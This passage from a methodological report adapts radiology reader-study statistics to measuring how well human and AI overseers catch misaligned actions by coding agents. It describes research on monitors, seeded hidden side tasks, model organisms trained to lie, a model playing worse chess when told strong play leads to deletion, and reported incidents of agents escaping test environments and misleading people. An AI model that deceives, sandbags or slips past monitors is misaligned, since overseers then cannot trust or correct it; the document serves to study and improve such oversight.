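The most direct way to obtain a misaligned case is to write one. Researchers plant these seeded cases, such as the dangerous command in Anthropic's approval experiment, among ordinary ones. They know exactly what the command would do and where it appears, but they may not know whether the surrounding cases are acceptable. If an overseer flags a real failure that nobody else has noticed, the researchers will count it as a false alarm. Companies can also seed live traffic to estimate how many real failures overseers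 miss and to keep overseers alert.

Text that researchers plant in a transcript can look out of place. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text into models' earlier answers and asked the models whether they had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 recognized between 9% and 35% of insertions that contradicted its usual preferences, depending on the method of insertion, and never denied writing its own text. Many insertions were recognizable because their style differed. In another test, the software had left hidden formatting tags in the messages, and the model mentioned them as a clue. These models were judging their own transcripts, but an AI overseer could use similar clues. Its hit rate would then partly measure how well it detects editing. Researchers can reduce this problem by inserting harmless text into the acceptable cases in the same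 way.

Researchers can also instruct a model to misbehave and let it write everything itself. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave agents an ordinary task and told some of them to complete a hidden side task as well, so the researchers knew which agents had something to hide. These instructions make the test less realistic, since an agent told to misbehave may act differently from one that misbehaves unprompted. A second model marked the first step towards the side task, and the researchers counted every later step in that session as misaligned. This labelling suits a monitor meant to detect whether the agent has done anything wrong so far. But if a developer approves commands one at a time, approving a harmless later command would count as a miss.

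Researchers can also train a model to misbehave, creating what they call a model organism. The transcript then contains no instruction to misbehave, and the behavior persists across conversations. Researchers know what they trained the model to do but can't be sure what it believes. Misbehavior that arises by accident may also look different.

Synthetic transcripts are easy to produce and check. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 of them, half of which contain a lie. About three-quarters extend existing datasets with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. When the reply contradicts facts earlier in the transcript, any reader can confirm the label. But Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of the settings are simple and unlike real deployment, and only 5.5% of the transcripts include any of the model's reasoning.

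Real incidents are the most realistic cases, and logs or the affected user can often confirm what happened. But they are a biased sample because they become known only if someone notices them, so the subtlest failures are missing. In 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models of the time never deceived strategically in natural settings, but researchers now have more real cases to study. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several incidents from 2026 in which agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and tried to mislead people.

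A panel can label cases from any of these sources, including those that no log or definitive test can resolve. This lets researchers use realistic material, but panelists can agree on a label and still be wrong. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, also warns in its retrospective on a lie-detection contest that an AI judge weaker than the model it is judging may be unable to label lies that depend on judgment and weighing evidence.

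### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Strategic deception is the hardest label to establish, because it depends on the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers currently lack examples they can label with confidence.

They illustrate the difficulty with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. An experimenter could test this by having the owner look skeptical. If the dog keeps whining, a learned habit is the more likely explanation. A single episode isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because they differ in what the dog would do in other circumstances.

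An animal's goals and beliefs are easier to identify than a language model's. Observers can safely assume that a dog wants things like food and safety, and can infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, they are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and the beliefs can change with the prompt. A chatbot also does little except talk, so if it makes two contradictory statements, no separate action shows which one it believes.

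Two of the three kinds of problem case that Smith and colleagues describe are trained reflexes, such as the model that learned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, and roleplay. In a roleplay prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent guarding classified documents after a security incident, and the president asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. The benchmark would label this answer dishonest. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which suggests it can recognize the scenes as artificial.

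In the remaining kind, the prompt changes what the model believes. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model. They found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen, though it nearly always dropped its MASK characters when told to stop roleplaying. They concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. If so, Gemini was being honest when it falsely claimed to be Qwen.

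The argument is convincing for short, staged conversations, which make up much of the available test material. It is weaker for agents, as Smith and colleagues partly accept, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. If an agent deletes a file and then reports that the file was never there, the log at least rules out simple ignorance.

### Lying as an easier target

One response is to set intent aside and study lying, which means saying something one believes to be false. Labelers then have to judge what the model believes, but not what it is trying to achieve. Lying is a simpler category than strategic deception. Smith and colleagues also call it broader, because a model can knowingly say false things without trying to mislead anyone. However, it excludes deception that uses only true statements, and Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't look for it.

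Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The conversation may state the fact clearly, for example in the output of a command the agent has just run. The model may state the fact itself when it has no reason to say otherwise. Or the model may have needed to learn the fact to do well in training. Only in the first case can an overseer recognize a lie from the transcript alone. The researchers demonstrate this with two models that deny having the same hidden goal, though only one of them is lying. Because the two transcripts are identical, no one could tell them apart, so a study of human overseers should leave out such pairs or report them separately.

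Anthropic's lie-detector datasets from August 2026 rely mainly on the second kind of evidence. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, 2026) asked a model a question neutrally, then asked it again under pressure. If the answers contradicted each other, they treated the second as a candidate lie. In one setting, a model found a winning chess move when told it was a strong player, but chose a worse move when told that playing too well would lead to its deletion. It stuck with that move when asked to reconsider. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with access to the correct answers and other background information. The full collection has about 200,000 labeled examples from 12 settings.

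GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the labels. Many of the errors were in cases where a model seemed to change its answer to please the user. Models sometimes change their answers at random, and the original rule had counted these changes as lies when they went in the user's direction. In a related setting that tests whether a model favors statements presented as its own, the review changed 46% of the labels.

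The corrected labels are probably better, but the evidence for this is thin. One human annotator labeled about ten examples in each of seven categories, and GPT-5 agreed with roughly 80% of those labels, ranging from 60% for deception games to 100% for flattery of the user. The judges' instructions are also inconsistent, because they exempt honest mistakes but their first definition of a lie covers any factually incorrect statement. Hopkins and colleagues say they find even their best labels hard to trust. They suggest wrong labels as one possible reason detectors with an AUC of 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds.

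Identifying lies also requires a correct answer key. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) rechecked a dataset that counts a model as lying if it answers a dangerous science question correctly in neutral settings but wrongly when the user mentions a harmful purpose. An AI reviewer disputed 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" labels because it disagreed with the answer key. If the reviewer was right, a perfect lie detector would seem to miss about a third of the lies in this dataset.

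A model trained to lie may not hold the belief it is supposed to be lying about, so it can be unclear whether its outputs are lies. Cooney and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They then trained their own, including one that treats the user as a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. To test for the belief, they asked this model for a French translation in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender, and it used the feminine forms. Across many such indirect questions, models of this type acted on the trained belief 60% of the time in one version and 78% in another.

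For their main test, Cooney and colleagues kept only the lies in which the model's written reasoning revealed its true belief. An AI judge that read this reasoning scored 0.82 on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, where guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that did not read it scored between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their selection favored the judge, a problem much like incorporation bias in medicine. Some such bias is hard to avoid because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already amounts to detecting the lie, so the test set leaves out lies that no current method can expose.

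### Verification bias

Even a perfect reference standard gives misleading results if researchers apply it mainly to suspicious cases. In the earlier example of 1,000 commands, the overseer flagged 7 of the 10 misaligned ones. If the company investigates only the flagged commands, it finds those 7 but not the other 3, so the hit rate appears to be 100% instead of 70%. Any overseer who caught at least one misaligned command would appear to have the same perfect hit rate.

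Doctors call this verification bias, and their form of it is milder because they biopsy some patients whose scans look normal. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example with 500 patients. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have cancer. Among biopsied patients, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

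The usual correction, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* attributes to Begg and Greenes, assumes that patients who had no biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result. At those rates, two-thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans have cancer, or about 67, and one-eighth of the 400 with normal scans do, or 50. The corrected hit rate is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

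This figure depends heavily on the five cancers that the scan missed. If it had missed three, which could easily happen by chance, the estimate would have been 69%, and with seven it would have been 49%. The correction also assumes that biopsied patients resemble the others with the same scan result. If doctors chose those 40 patients because they had other worrying symptoms, the correction overstates the number of missed cancers. A company correcting its own figures should therefore investigate a random sample of the commands its overseers passed. Its estimate will be rough if it finds only a few misses.

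### What wrong labels do to the hit rate

When misaligned cases are rare, a small share of wrong labels can make the measured hit rate far too low. Suppose 2% of 10,000 cases are misaligned, and the overseer has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The labelers recognize all 200 misaligned cases but also label 5% of the acceptable cases, or 490, as misaligned. If their errors are independent of the overseer's, the overseer flags about 10% of these mislabeled cases, as it does other acceptable ones. It therefore flags about 229 of the 690 cases labeled misaligned, for a measured hit rate of about 33%.

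| | Cases | Flagged by the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Truly misaligned | 200 | 180 |
| Acceptable, but labeled misaligned | 490 | 49 |
| All cases labeled misaligned | 690 | 229 (33%) |
| All cases labeled acceptable | 9,310 | 931 (10%) |

The overseer appears to catch only 33% of misaligned cases, and the measured d′ falls from 2.56 to 0.85. Most of the apparent misses are acceptable cases that labelers wrongly marked as misaligned and the overseer rightly passed. If half of the cases were misaligned, the same labelers would reduce the measured hit rate only to 86%. In the original mix of cases, if labelers instead overlooked 5% of the misaligned ones and made no other errors, the measured hit rate would stay at 90% and the false-alarm rate would barely change.

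At a 2% base rate, labelers could mislabel only about one in 700 acceptable cases if the measured hit rate is to stay above 85%. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of their labels are wrong, using another AI model's judgment as the truth. That error rate is good for their dataset, in which half the transcripts contain lies. But if labelers mislabeled the same share of acceptable cases at a 2% base rate, an overseer with a true hit rate of 90% would have a measured hit rate of 69%.

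*Assessing Diagnostic Tests* finds the same pattern in medicine. When experts interpret both the test and the reference standard unreliably, the hit rate and the share of healthy patients correctly cleared both look too low. The size of these errors depends on how common the disease is. The paper's correction uses kappa, which measures how much experts agree beyond chance, so several experts need to label the same cases.

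If labelers and overseers make the same mistakes, the bias can instead make overseers look more accurate than they are. Suppose the 490 mislabeled cases look suspicious to everyone, and the overseer's 980 false alarms include all of them. Half of the false alarms would then count as hits. The measured hit rate would be 97% and the false-alarm rate 5%, both better than the true rates. This is a risk when labelers and overseers read the same transcript and have similar training.

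### What to report about labels

A study of overseers should define exactly what each label means, because "the user did not authorize this command" and "the model was trying to deceive the user" need different evidence. It should also report whether a label applies to one action or a whole session, where the cases came from, and how the researchers checked the cases they labeled acceptable. If they relied on later complaints or incident reports, the study should report how long they waited for them.

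If a panel decided which outputs were misaligned, the report should describe who its members were, how they reached decisions and what they saw, including whether they knew the overseers' verdicts. *METRIC* mentions having the panel decide first without the test result and then again with it. That was impractical for a large trial of bowel scans, but it may be feasible for a few hundred transcripts. Publishing both sets of labels would show how much seeing the overseers' verdicts changed the panel's decisions.

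Researchers should publish how often labelers agreed before discussion, for each type of case, and how many labels later changed. They shouldn't force a yes or no on every doubtful case. *Dichotomization of the reference standard* (Jenniskens, Naaktgeboren and colleagues, 2018) argues that this can bias the accuracy estimates. A simple alternative is to mark these cases as uncertain and calculate the results twice, counting them first as misaligned and then as acceptable.

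Finally, the study should estimate label errors separately for misaligned and acceptable cases. In the 10,000-case example, an overall error rate of 1% means 100 wrong labels. The measured hit rate is still 90% if all 100 are misaligned cases labeled acceptable, but it falls to 63% if all 100 are acceptable cases labeled misaligned.

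## Study designs with many overseers and many cases

Researchers who have cases with labels they trust can count how many failures a particular overseer catches. But they usually want to know how well such overseers would do in general, including people who weren't in the study and transcripts the agent hasn't produced yet. One person's score is a poor guide to that. When Gennaro and colleagues asked four radiologists to look for the same 119 cancers on contrast-enhanced mammograms, the share each radiologist caught ranged from 74% to 89%. Radiologists therefore use the multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, in which several readers each judge many cases and the analysis accounts for chance variation in which readers and cases were chosen.

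### Why 500 judgments carry less information than they seem to

Suppose five overseers each rate the same 100 misaligned transcripts from 1 (not suspicious) to 5 (very suspicious), and researchers want the average rating. The 500 ratings are not independent, because a transcript that hides its failure well will get low ratings from all five overseers, and a trusting overseer will give low ratings to most of the transcripts. Pooling the ratings as if they were independent ignores this, but some older software required pooling. According to *Evaluation of VGC Analyzer by Comparison with Gold Standard ROC Software*, a program called ROCFIT could handle ratings from only one reader, so researchers with several readers had to combine their data.

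A simple formula separates the sources of chance. With R overseers and C cases,

variance of the average = σ²(reader)/R + σ²(case)/C + σ²(reader×case)/(R × C)

The reader variance measures how much overseers differ in their average ratings. The case variance measures how much transcripts differ in how suspicious they look to overseers in general. The last term covers an overseer's particular reaction to a particular transcript, as well as inconsistency in the overseer's ratings. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, attributes such reactions to differences in readers' training, experience and previous cases.

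Take invented variances of 0.002 for readers, 0.10 for cases and 0.15 for the combination. Five overseers and 100 cases give

0.002/5 + 0.10/100 + 0.15/500 = 0.0004 + 0.0010 + 0.0003 = 0.0017

The standard error is the square root, about 0.041. Pooling the ratings would divide the total variance, 0.252, by 500 and give a standard error of 0.022. The 500 ratings provide as much information as about 148 independent ones, and a nominal 95% interval based on the pooled standard error would miss the true average about 29% of the time.

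| Overseers | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.037 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.028 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0.032 |

Doubling the cases helps about as much here as recruiting unlimited overseers. Researchers should compare σ²(reader)/R with σ²(case)/C, and add readers if the first is larger or cases if the second is. With the variances above, a radiologist who has read 20 cases would provide more information by reading 20 more than a second radiologist would by reading the same 20, because the case term (0.10/20 = 0.005) is larger than the reader term (0.002). Dendumrongsup and colleagues claim the opposite, which is a common argument for adding readers and would be correct if the reader variance were 0.02. People who review AI agents have no common training or licensing exam, so they may well differ more than radiologists do, and only a pilot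 study can show whether they do.

For the hit rate, C is the number of misaligned cases only. If 20 of the 100 transcripts were misaligned, the standard error of the average rating would be 0.083 for the misaligned transcripts and 0.045 for the 80 acceptable ones. Adding acceptable transcripts would not reduce the 0.083. Misaligned cases are also the hardest to find and label, so their number usually limits how precise a study can be.

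### Deciding who reads what

Most MRMC studies compare two conditions, such as two ways of displaying the same scan. In a fully crossed study, every reader judges every case under both conditions. Differences in how lenient readers are and how difficult cases are then affect both conditions similarly, so they largely cancel out of the comparison.

In a nested study, each reader works under only one condition, or each case appears under only one. In a study by Gennaro and colleagues, the same four radiologists read mammograms with and without contrast, but a different four read the MRI scans, so the comparison with MRI was nested. The average AUCs for contrast mammography and MRI were almost identical, at 0.936 and 0.933. However, the MRI readers had 8 to 15 years of experience with their method and the mammography readers had 2 to 5 years with theirs, so the comparison reflects both the quality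 of the scans and the skill of the readers.

Nesting readers also takes more work. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) gives an example in which a fully crossed study needs 8 readers, 134 cases and 2,144 readings. A study with separate readers for each condition needs 20 readers, 135 cases and 2,700 readings to have the same chance of finding a difference. Some comparisons cannot be fully crossed. Comparing security specialists with ordinary developers requires different people, and comparing two agents requires different transcripts, because each agent produces its own.

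A split-plot study divides readers and cases into groups, and each group's readers judge only that group's cases, under both conditions. It suits tasks where no reader has time to judge every case. Gallas describes VIPER, a comparison of digital and film mammography that used this design with 20 radiologists in four groups. The table compares one part of VIPER with Gallas's model of a fully crossed alternative.

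| | Split-plot | Fully crossed (modeled) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers in the study | 80 | 30 |
| Cancers per reader | 20 | 30 |
| Other cases in the study | 308 | 308 |
| Other cases per reader | 154 | 308 |
| Standard error of hit rate | 0.038 | 0.056 |
| Standard error of false-alarm rate | 0.040 | 0.039 |
| Standard error of AUC | 0.023 | 0.041 |

The radiologists in VIPER read half as many of the cancer-free cases, yet the estimate of the false-alarm rate was almost as precise. The estimate of the hit rate was more precise, mainly because the study included 80 cancers instead of 30. Splitting the work makes it practical to include the extra cancers. As rules of thumb, Gallas suggests giving each reader at least 20 cases of each kind and having at least three readers judge each case.

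Hillis (2023) writes in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* that radiology studies usually have 4 to 10 readers, 25 to 100 diseased cases and a similar number of healthy cases.

### Order, memory and the share of positive cases

Readers learn as they go and then get tired, so researchers show each reader the cases in a different random order to keep the same cases from always coming last. They also vary which condition comes first. In VIPER, readers saw one set of cases on film and another in digital form, then saw each set in the other format in a second session.

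Readers who judge a case twice may remember it, so studies usually include a washout period, a gap between readings long enough for them to forget. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes a gap of at least a month as common. In VIPER, the shortest gap was 27 days, and half of the gaps were 50 days or longer.

Researchers should also keep the base rate secret from overseers, because those who know that half the transcripts show misaligned behavior have good reason to flag more of them.

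Studies normally include far more positive cases than participants would see at work, a practice called enrichment. At a base rate of 1%, an overseer would have to read about 5,000 transcripts to see 50 misaligned ones. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study with 17 radiologists in Singapore, used 500 cases, half of them cancers. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, FDA staff note that the hit rate, false-alarm rate and AUC don't depend arithmetically on the share of positive cases. Precision does depend on it, so researchers have to recalculate precision for the real base rate. All of these measures could still change if people behave differently when failures are rare. The added failures should be no more blatant than ordinary ones.

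### Three ways to analyze the results

Five readers working under two conditions produce just ten AUCs. The analyst has to test whether the average difference between conditions is larger than chance in the choice of readers and cases could explain. Radiologists mainly use three methods for this test.

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published theirs in 1992. It converts each AUC into one number per case, called a pseudovalue, by leaving out each case in turn. With c cases,

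pseudovalue = c × (AUC from all cases) − (c − 1) × (AUC without this case)

The overseer who rated ten commands in the earlier ROC example had an AUC of 0.854. Leaving out the misaligned command rated only 2 raises the AUC to 0.944, so that command's pseudovalue is 0.04. Leaving out the misaligned command rated 5 lowers the AUC to 0.806, which gives a pseudovalue of 1.29. A low pseudovalue marks a case the overseer handled badly. The ten pseudovalues average 0.854, the same as the overseer's full AUC.

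Researchers calculate pseudovalues for every reader and condition, then apply a standard analysis of variance to them as if they were ordinary measurements. The analysis compares the average difference between conditions with how much that difference varies from reader to reader and from case to case. *Effect of Image Enhancement Filters on the Detection of Periapical Radiolucent Lesions*, a study of dental X-rays, calculated its pseudovalues by leaving out each of its 56 cases in turn.

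The method turns a few AUCs into many pseudovalues. In an example from *DBM method background*, two conditions, five readers and 200 cases yield 2,000 of them. Statisticians have criticized the assumption that these values are independent, since any two from the same reader come from almost the same ratings. According to *Recent developments in the Dorfman Berbaum Metz procedure*, the original version also found differences too rarely and had no satisfactory theory behind it. Later versions fix these problems, largely by treating the method as a special case of the next method.

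Obuchowski and Rockette's method, from 1995, works with the AUCs themselves. It models the AUC of reader j under condition i as

AUC(i, j) = μ + τ(i) + R(j) + τR(i, j) + ε(i, j)

Here μ is the overall average, τ(i) is the effect of the condition, and R(j) is how far the reader scores above or below the others. The term τR(i, j) allows some readers to benefit more from a condition than others. The error, ε(i, j), comes from which cases happen to be in the study and from the reader's inconsistency.

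The errors in the overseers' AUCs are correlated because the overseers share cases. If the study happens to include many easy failures, everyone's AUC is too high. An ordinary analysis of variance would assume that the errors are independent, so the model includes three covariances, which measure how much the errors of two AUCs vary together.

| Covariance | Conditions | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cov1 | different | same |
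| Cov2 | same | different |
| Cov3 | different | different |

Researchers can estimate these by leaving out cases, as above, or by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the cases with replacement. The test statistic for r readers is

F = MS(T) / [MS(T×R) + r × max(Cov2 − Cov3, 0)]

With two conditions, MS(T) is r/2 times the squared difference between the average AUCs. MS(T×R) reflects how much that difference varies between readers. Cov2 measures the chance error that readers share within one condition. Cov3 measures the part of that error that carries over to the other condition and so cancels out of the comparison. The remainder, Cov2 − Cov3, doesn't shrink as researchers add readers, so the formula multiplies it by r.

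Hillis and Schartz illustrate the method with five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display. Of the 114 patients, 45 had a tear. The average AUCs were 0.941 and 0.897, a difference of 0.044, so MS(T) is 5/2 × 0.044², or about 0.0048. The published correlations imply that Cov2 − Cov3 is about 0.0001, which adds roughly 0.0005 to the denominator of F. The published p-value implies that MS(T×R) was about 0.00055, so F is about 4.5.

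The p-value also depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data stands behind the denominator. For two conditions, Hillis's formula is

degrees of freedom = (r − 1) × (whole denominator / MS(T×R))²

This gives about 15 and a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Leaving out the covariance term would amount to a paired t-test on the five radiologists, with a p-value of about 0.04, but the conclusion would apply only to those 114 patients.

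Gallas's 2006 "one-shot" method estimates variance without this model or repeated resampling. It takes each reader's pair scores, the values of 1, ½ or 0 that gave the AUC in the ten-command example, multiplies them two at a time and compares the average products. If two scores that share only a reader have a higher average product than two that share nothing, the readers differ in skill. Two scores can share a reader, a misaligned case, an acceptable case or any combination of these, which makes seven components of variance. The calculation uses whatever scores exist, so it works for split-plot studies and other incomplete designs.

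The method can fail when the two conditions are nearly the same. Hillis showed that, for two conditions, its test statistic equals a version of Obuchowski and Rockette's without the rule that replaces a negative Cov2 − Cov3 with zero. In simulations of two identical conditions with three readers and 50 cases, about 10% of samples produced a negative variance estimate, which leaves the test undefined. With ten readers and 100 cases, the share fell to 0.3%. Researchers comparing two slightly different approval screens with a handful of overseers should therefore keep the rule.

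### How many readers and cases a comparison needs

Hillis and Schartz used the aorta data to calculate how large a new study would have to be to have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of 0.05. Eight readers would need 134 cases, six would need 170, and five would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would not be enough. They recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, if the results are meant to apply to readers outside the study.

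A study can be smaller if its conclusions cover only the people who took part. With five readers, it would then need 126 cases instead of 213. *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* calculated its confidence intervals this way, resampling patients but keeping the same eight radiologists. This approach would be reasonable for a company that only wants to know how its five reviewers perform, or for a test of one particular AI overseer. It would not support a claim about developers in general.

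A study that is too small often finds no significant difference, which researchers can mistake for proof that the conditions are equally good. The 95% confidence interval in the aorta study ran from just below zero to 0.088. If a difference of 0.08 would matter to patients, the study can't rule out an important difference. To show that a new method is not much worse, researchers should decide in advance how large a loss they would accept, then check that the interval excludes any larger loss. Gennaro and colleagues set the limit at 0.05. Their interval for contrast mammography minus MRI ran from −0.034 to 0.041, so contrast mammography met the limit overall. It did not meet the limit among high-risk women, where the interval began at −0.063.

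### What published studies leave out

Dendumrongsup and colleagues' review of 51 MRMC studies, described earlier, also examined how well researchers reported their designs. In 28 studies, the reviewers couldn't tell whether readers knew how common the disease was, and in 14, they couldn't tell whether the order of cases was random. Forty-seven studies were fully crossed, but researchers didn't state this in 23 of them. The typical study had six readers. Washout periods ranged from three hours to two months, and 17 studies had none because readers judged each case under all conditions in one sitting.

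The results had gaps too. Twenty-one studies included no ROC curve. Thirteen gave only averages, so it is unclear whether one unusual reader produced the effect. Five didn't clearly report how many patients had the disease. In 16 studies, the researchers presented a non-significant difference as evidence that two methods were equivalent.

The reviewers looked for studies that cited statistical papers, so the sample was probably better than average. Most of the studies date from 2010 to 2012, and reporting may have improved since. But Marra (2024) still complains in *G4 & the balanced metric family* that MRMC papers often omit the full table of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes.

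### A study of people who review coding agents

The same methods could test whether developers detect unauthorized actions better when they can read the agent's own messages or when they see only its commands and the results. Reading the messages might help a developer understand why an alarming command is harmless, but it might also persuade them to accept a dangerous one. Anthropic hides the messages from its AI overseer because of that risk.

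The study would use 160 sessions by current coding agents, half of them misaligned. A misaligned session contains at least one action the user did not authorize, such as using credentials the agent found or deleting a shared resource. Each acceptable session should come from the same model as a misaligned one and be about as long. Some acceptable sessions should include alarming actions that the user authorized, so that overseers can't do well by flagging every deletion.

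Every session should come from a different task, because sessions in which agents attempt the same task are not independent. FDA staff give the same warning about several images of one patient. Agents should work in test environments where they can do no harm. If too few agents misbehave without being told to, researchers can add seeded cases and report the results for seeded and unseeded cases separately.

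Twenty-four developers from several companies would act as overseers. All use coding agents at work, and none helped create or label the sessions. They would practice on ten other sessions, with feedback. The researchers would tell them that some sessions in the study contain unauthorized actions, but not how many. The researchers would divide the study sessions into four sets, each with 20 misaligned and 20 acceptable sessions.

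| Overseers | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | commands only | with messages | | |
| 7–12 | with messages | commands only | | |
| 13–18 | | | commands only | with messages |
| 19–24 | | | with messages | commands only |

Each developer works under both conditions but never reads the same session twice. Half of the developers in each row start with the commands-only condition, and each developer gets the sessions in a different random order.

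After each session, the developer answers yes or no to "Did the agent do anything the user had not authorized?" and then rates their suspicion from 0 to 100. Following Gallas's advice, the researchers should tell developers that the scores are for ranking cases and are not probabilities, and that nobody is grading them personally. The software should require a rating for every session, including those where the developer answers no, to avoid the many automatic zeros that spoiled the colonography study. Developers who answer yes also identify the step that worried them. A developer who flags a misaligned session because of a harmless command has not detected the failure, so the researchers should count such hits separately.

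Before the agent starts, the researchers write down what the user permits. After it finishes, they replay its commands to establish what each one did. Three labelers then label every session independently. They can see the replay but not the overseers' answers. The researchers report the results twice, once counting any unsettled cases as misaligned and once counting them as aligned.

The main results are the hit rate and false-alarm rate under each condition, with intervals that account for random variation in which developers and sessions were sampled. The difference in AUC helps show whether the messages changed discriminability or only the threshold. Gallas's method can handle the incomplete layout.

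VIPER measured its hit rate with 400 readings of 80 cancers, with a standard error of 0.038. This study would have 480 readings of 80 misaligned sessions under each condition, so a reasonable guess for the standard error of its hit rate is about 0.04. The formulas of Hillis and Schartz can be extended to this layout to estimate the precision of the AUC difference. The next table assumes an AUC of 0.80, a reader-by-condition variance of 0.0005, and error correlations of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.30 for Cov1, Cov2 and Cov3, all plausible values for radiology. It also assumes that a session takes six minutes to read.

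| Layout for 24 overseers | Sessions in the study | Hours per overseer | Standard error of AUC difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads the same 40 sessions twice | 40 | 8 | 0.039 |
| Four sets, each session read once | 160 | 8 | 0.025 |
| Everyone reads all 160 sessions twice | 160 | 32 | 0.020 |

Using four times as many sessions makes the result much more precise without adding reading time. Having everyone read every session takes four times as long and adds little precision. The proposed study would have an 80% chance of detecting an AUC difference of about 0.07. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would require about twice as many developers and sessions. A pilot should come first, because overseers of AI may vary more than radiologists do.

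The published report should give each developer's table of outcomes under each condition and plot the ratings as points on an ROC graph. It should give the share of developers who flagged each session, which would show whether a few very obscure failures account for most of the misses. It should also name the models, describe the developers' experience and report how often the labelers disagreed.

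### Problems that scans do not pose

Medical scans can also take a long time to read. Gennaro and colleagues put the time for a breast MRI at 10 to 15 minutes. But a scan is fairly predictable in size, whereas an agent can work for hours and produce a log that nobody would read in full. Cutting the log to a convenient length may remove the sentence in which the user gave permission for an action, which changes the right answer for the case. Choosing only short sessions avoids this but leaves out failures that develop slowly. A better compromise is to include some long sessions, let overseers search them as they would at work, and record which parts they open and how long they take.

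Transcripts are also easier to remember than mammograms. A radiologist may not recognize one image among hundreds, but a developer who has read about an agent wiping a database will probably remember it a month later. A developer who has read the agent's explanation also can't judge the same commands as if they had never seen it. This is the main reason for having each developer read each session only once. The drawback is that the study provides little evidence about how the messages affected any one developer, because each developer read different sessions under each condition.

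A washout period would also take time that AI researchers don't have. Mammograms from several years ago still resemble today's, but developers may replace a model within months, and its successor may fail in different ways. Researchers can repeat the study on sessions from the new model, using the same instructions, rating scale and labeling rules. Hillis and Schartz note that MRMC papers rarely report their variance estimates. Publishing them would let researchers choose the size of later rounds without another pilot. Each round should also include some sessions from the previous one, judged by people who haven't seen them, so that researchers can tell whether a change in the hit rate comes from the model or from the overseers.

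Comparing two models is harder than comparing two displays, because each model produces its own sessions, so differences in session difficulty no longer cancel out. If each model's hit rate has a standard error of 0.04, the standard error of the difference between them can be as high as 0.057. A drop of ten percentage points from one model to the next could still be due to chance.

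## What rare failures do to alerts and to estimates of missed cases

Researchers can measure an overseer's hit rate and false-alarm rate in a reader study, but they still have to work out what share of the overseer's alerts will be real in ordinary traffic, where misaligned cases are much rarer. That rarity also makes it hard to estimate how many cases the overseer misses.

### Precision at different base rates

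Suppose a share p of all cases is misaligned, and an overseer has a hit rate of H and a false-alarm rate of F. Correct flags then make up pH of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − p)F. By Bayes' rule,

precision = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

The same rule is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that a flag is correct = [p / (1 − p)] × (H / F)

The likelihood ratio, H/F, is how many times as often the overseer flags a misaligned case as an acceptable one. For the overseer of 1,000 invented commands, it was 70% divided by 6.4%, or 11. One command in 100 was misaligned, so the odds that a command was misaligned were 1 to 99 before the overseer reviewed it. Multiplying those odds by 11 gives the odds for a flagged command, 11 to 99, or 1 to 9. The precision was therefore 10%, meaning that one flagged command in 10 was misaligned.

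When failures are rare, precision falls almost in proportion to the base rate, and a better hit rate helps little. Raising this overseer's hit rate from 70% to 100% would multiply the odds that an alert is a real failure by only 1.4, while cutting its false-alarm rate to a tenth would multiply them by ten.

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the AI overseer that approves or blocks commands in Claude Code's auto mode. The overseer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, so its likelihood ratio is about 208. The table applies these rates to a million actions.

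| Base rate | Misaligned actions | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

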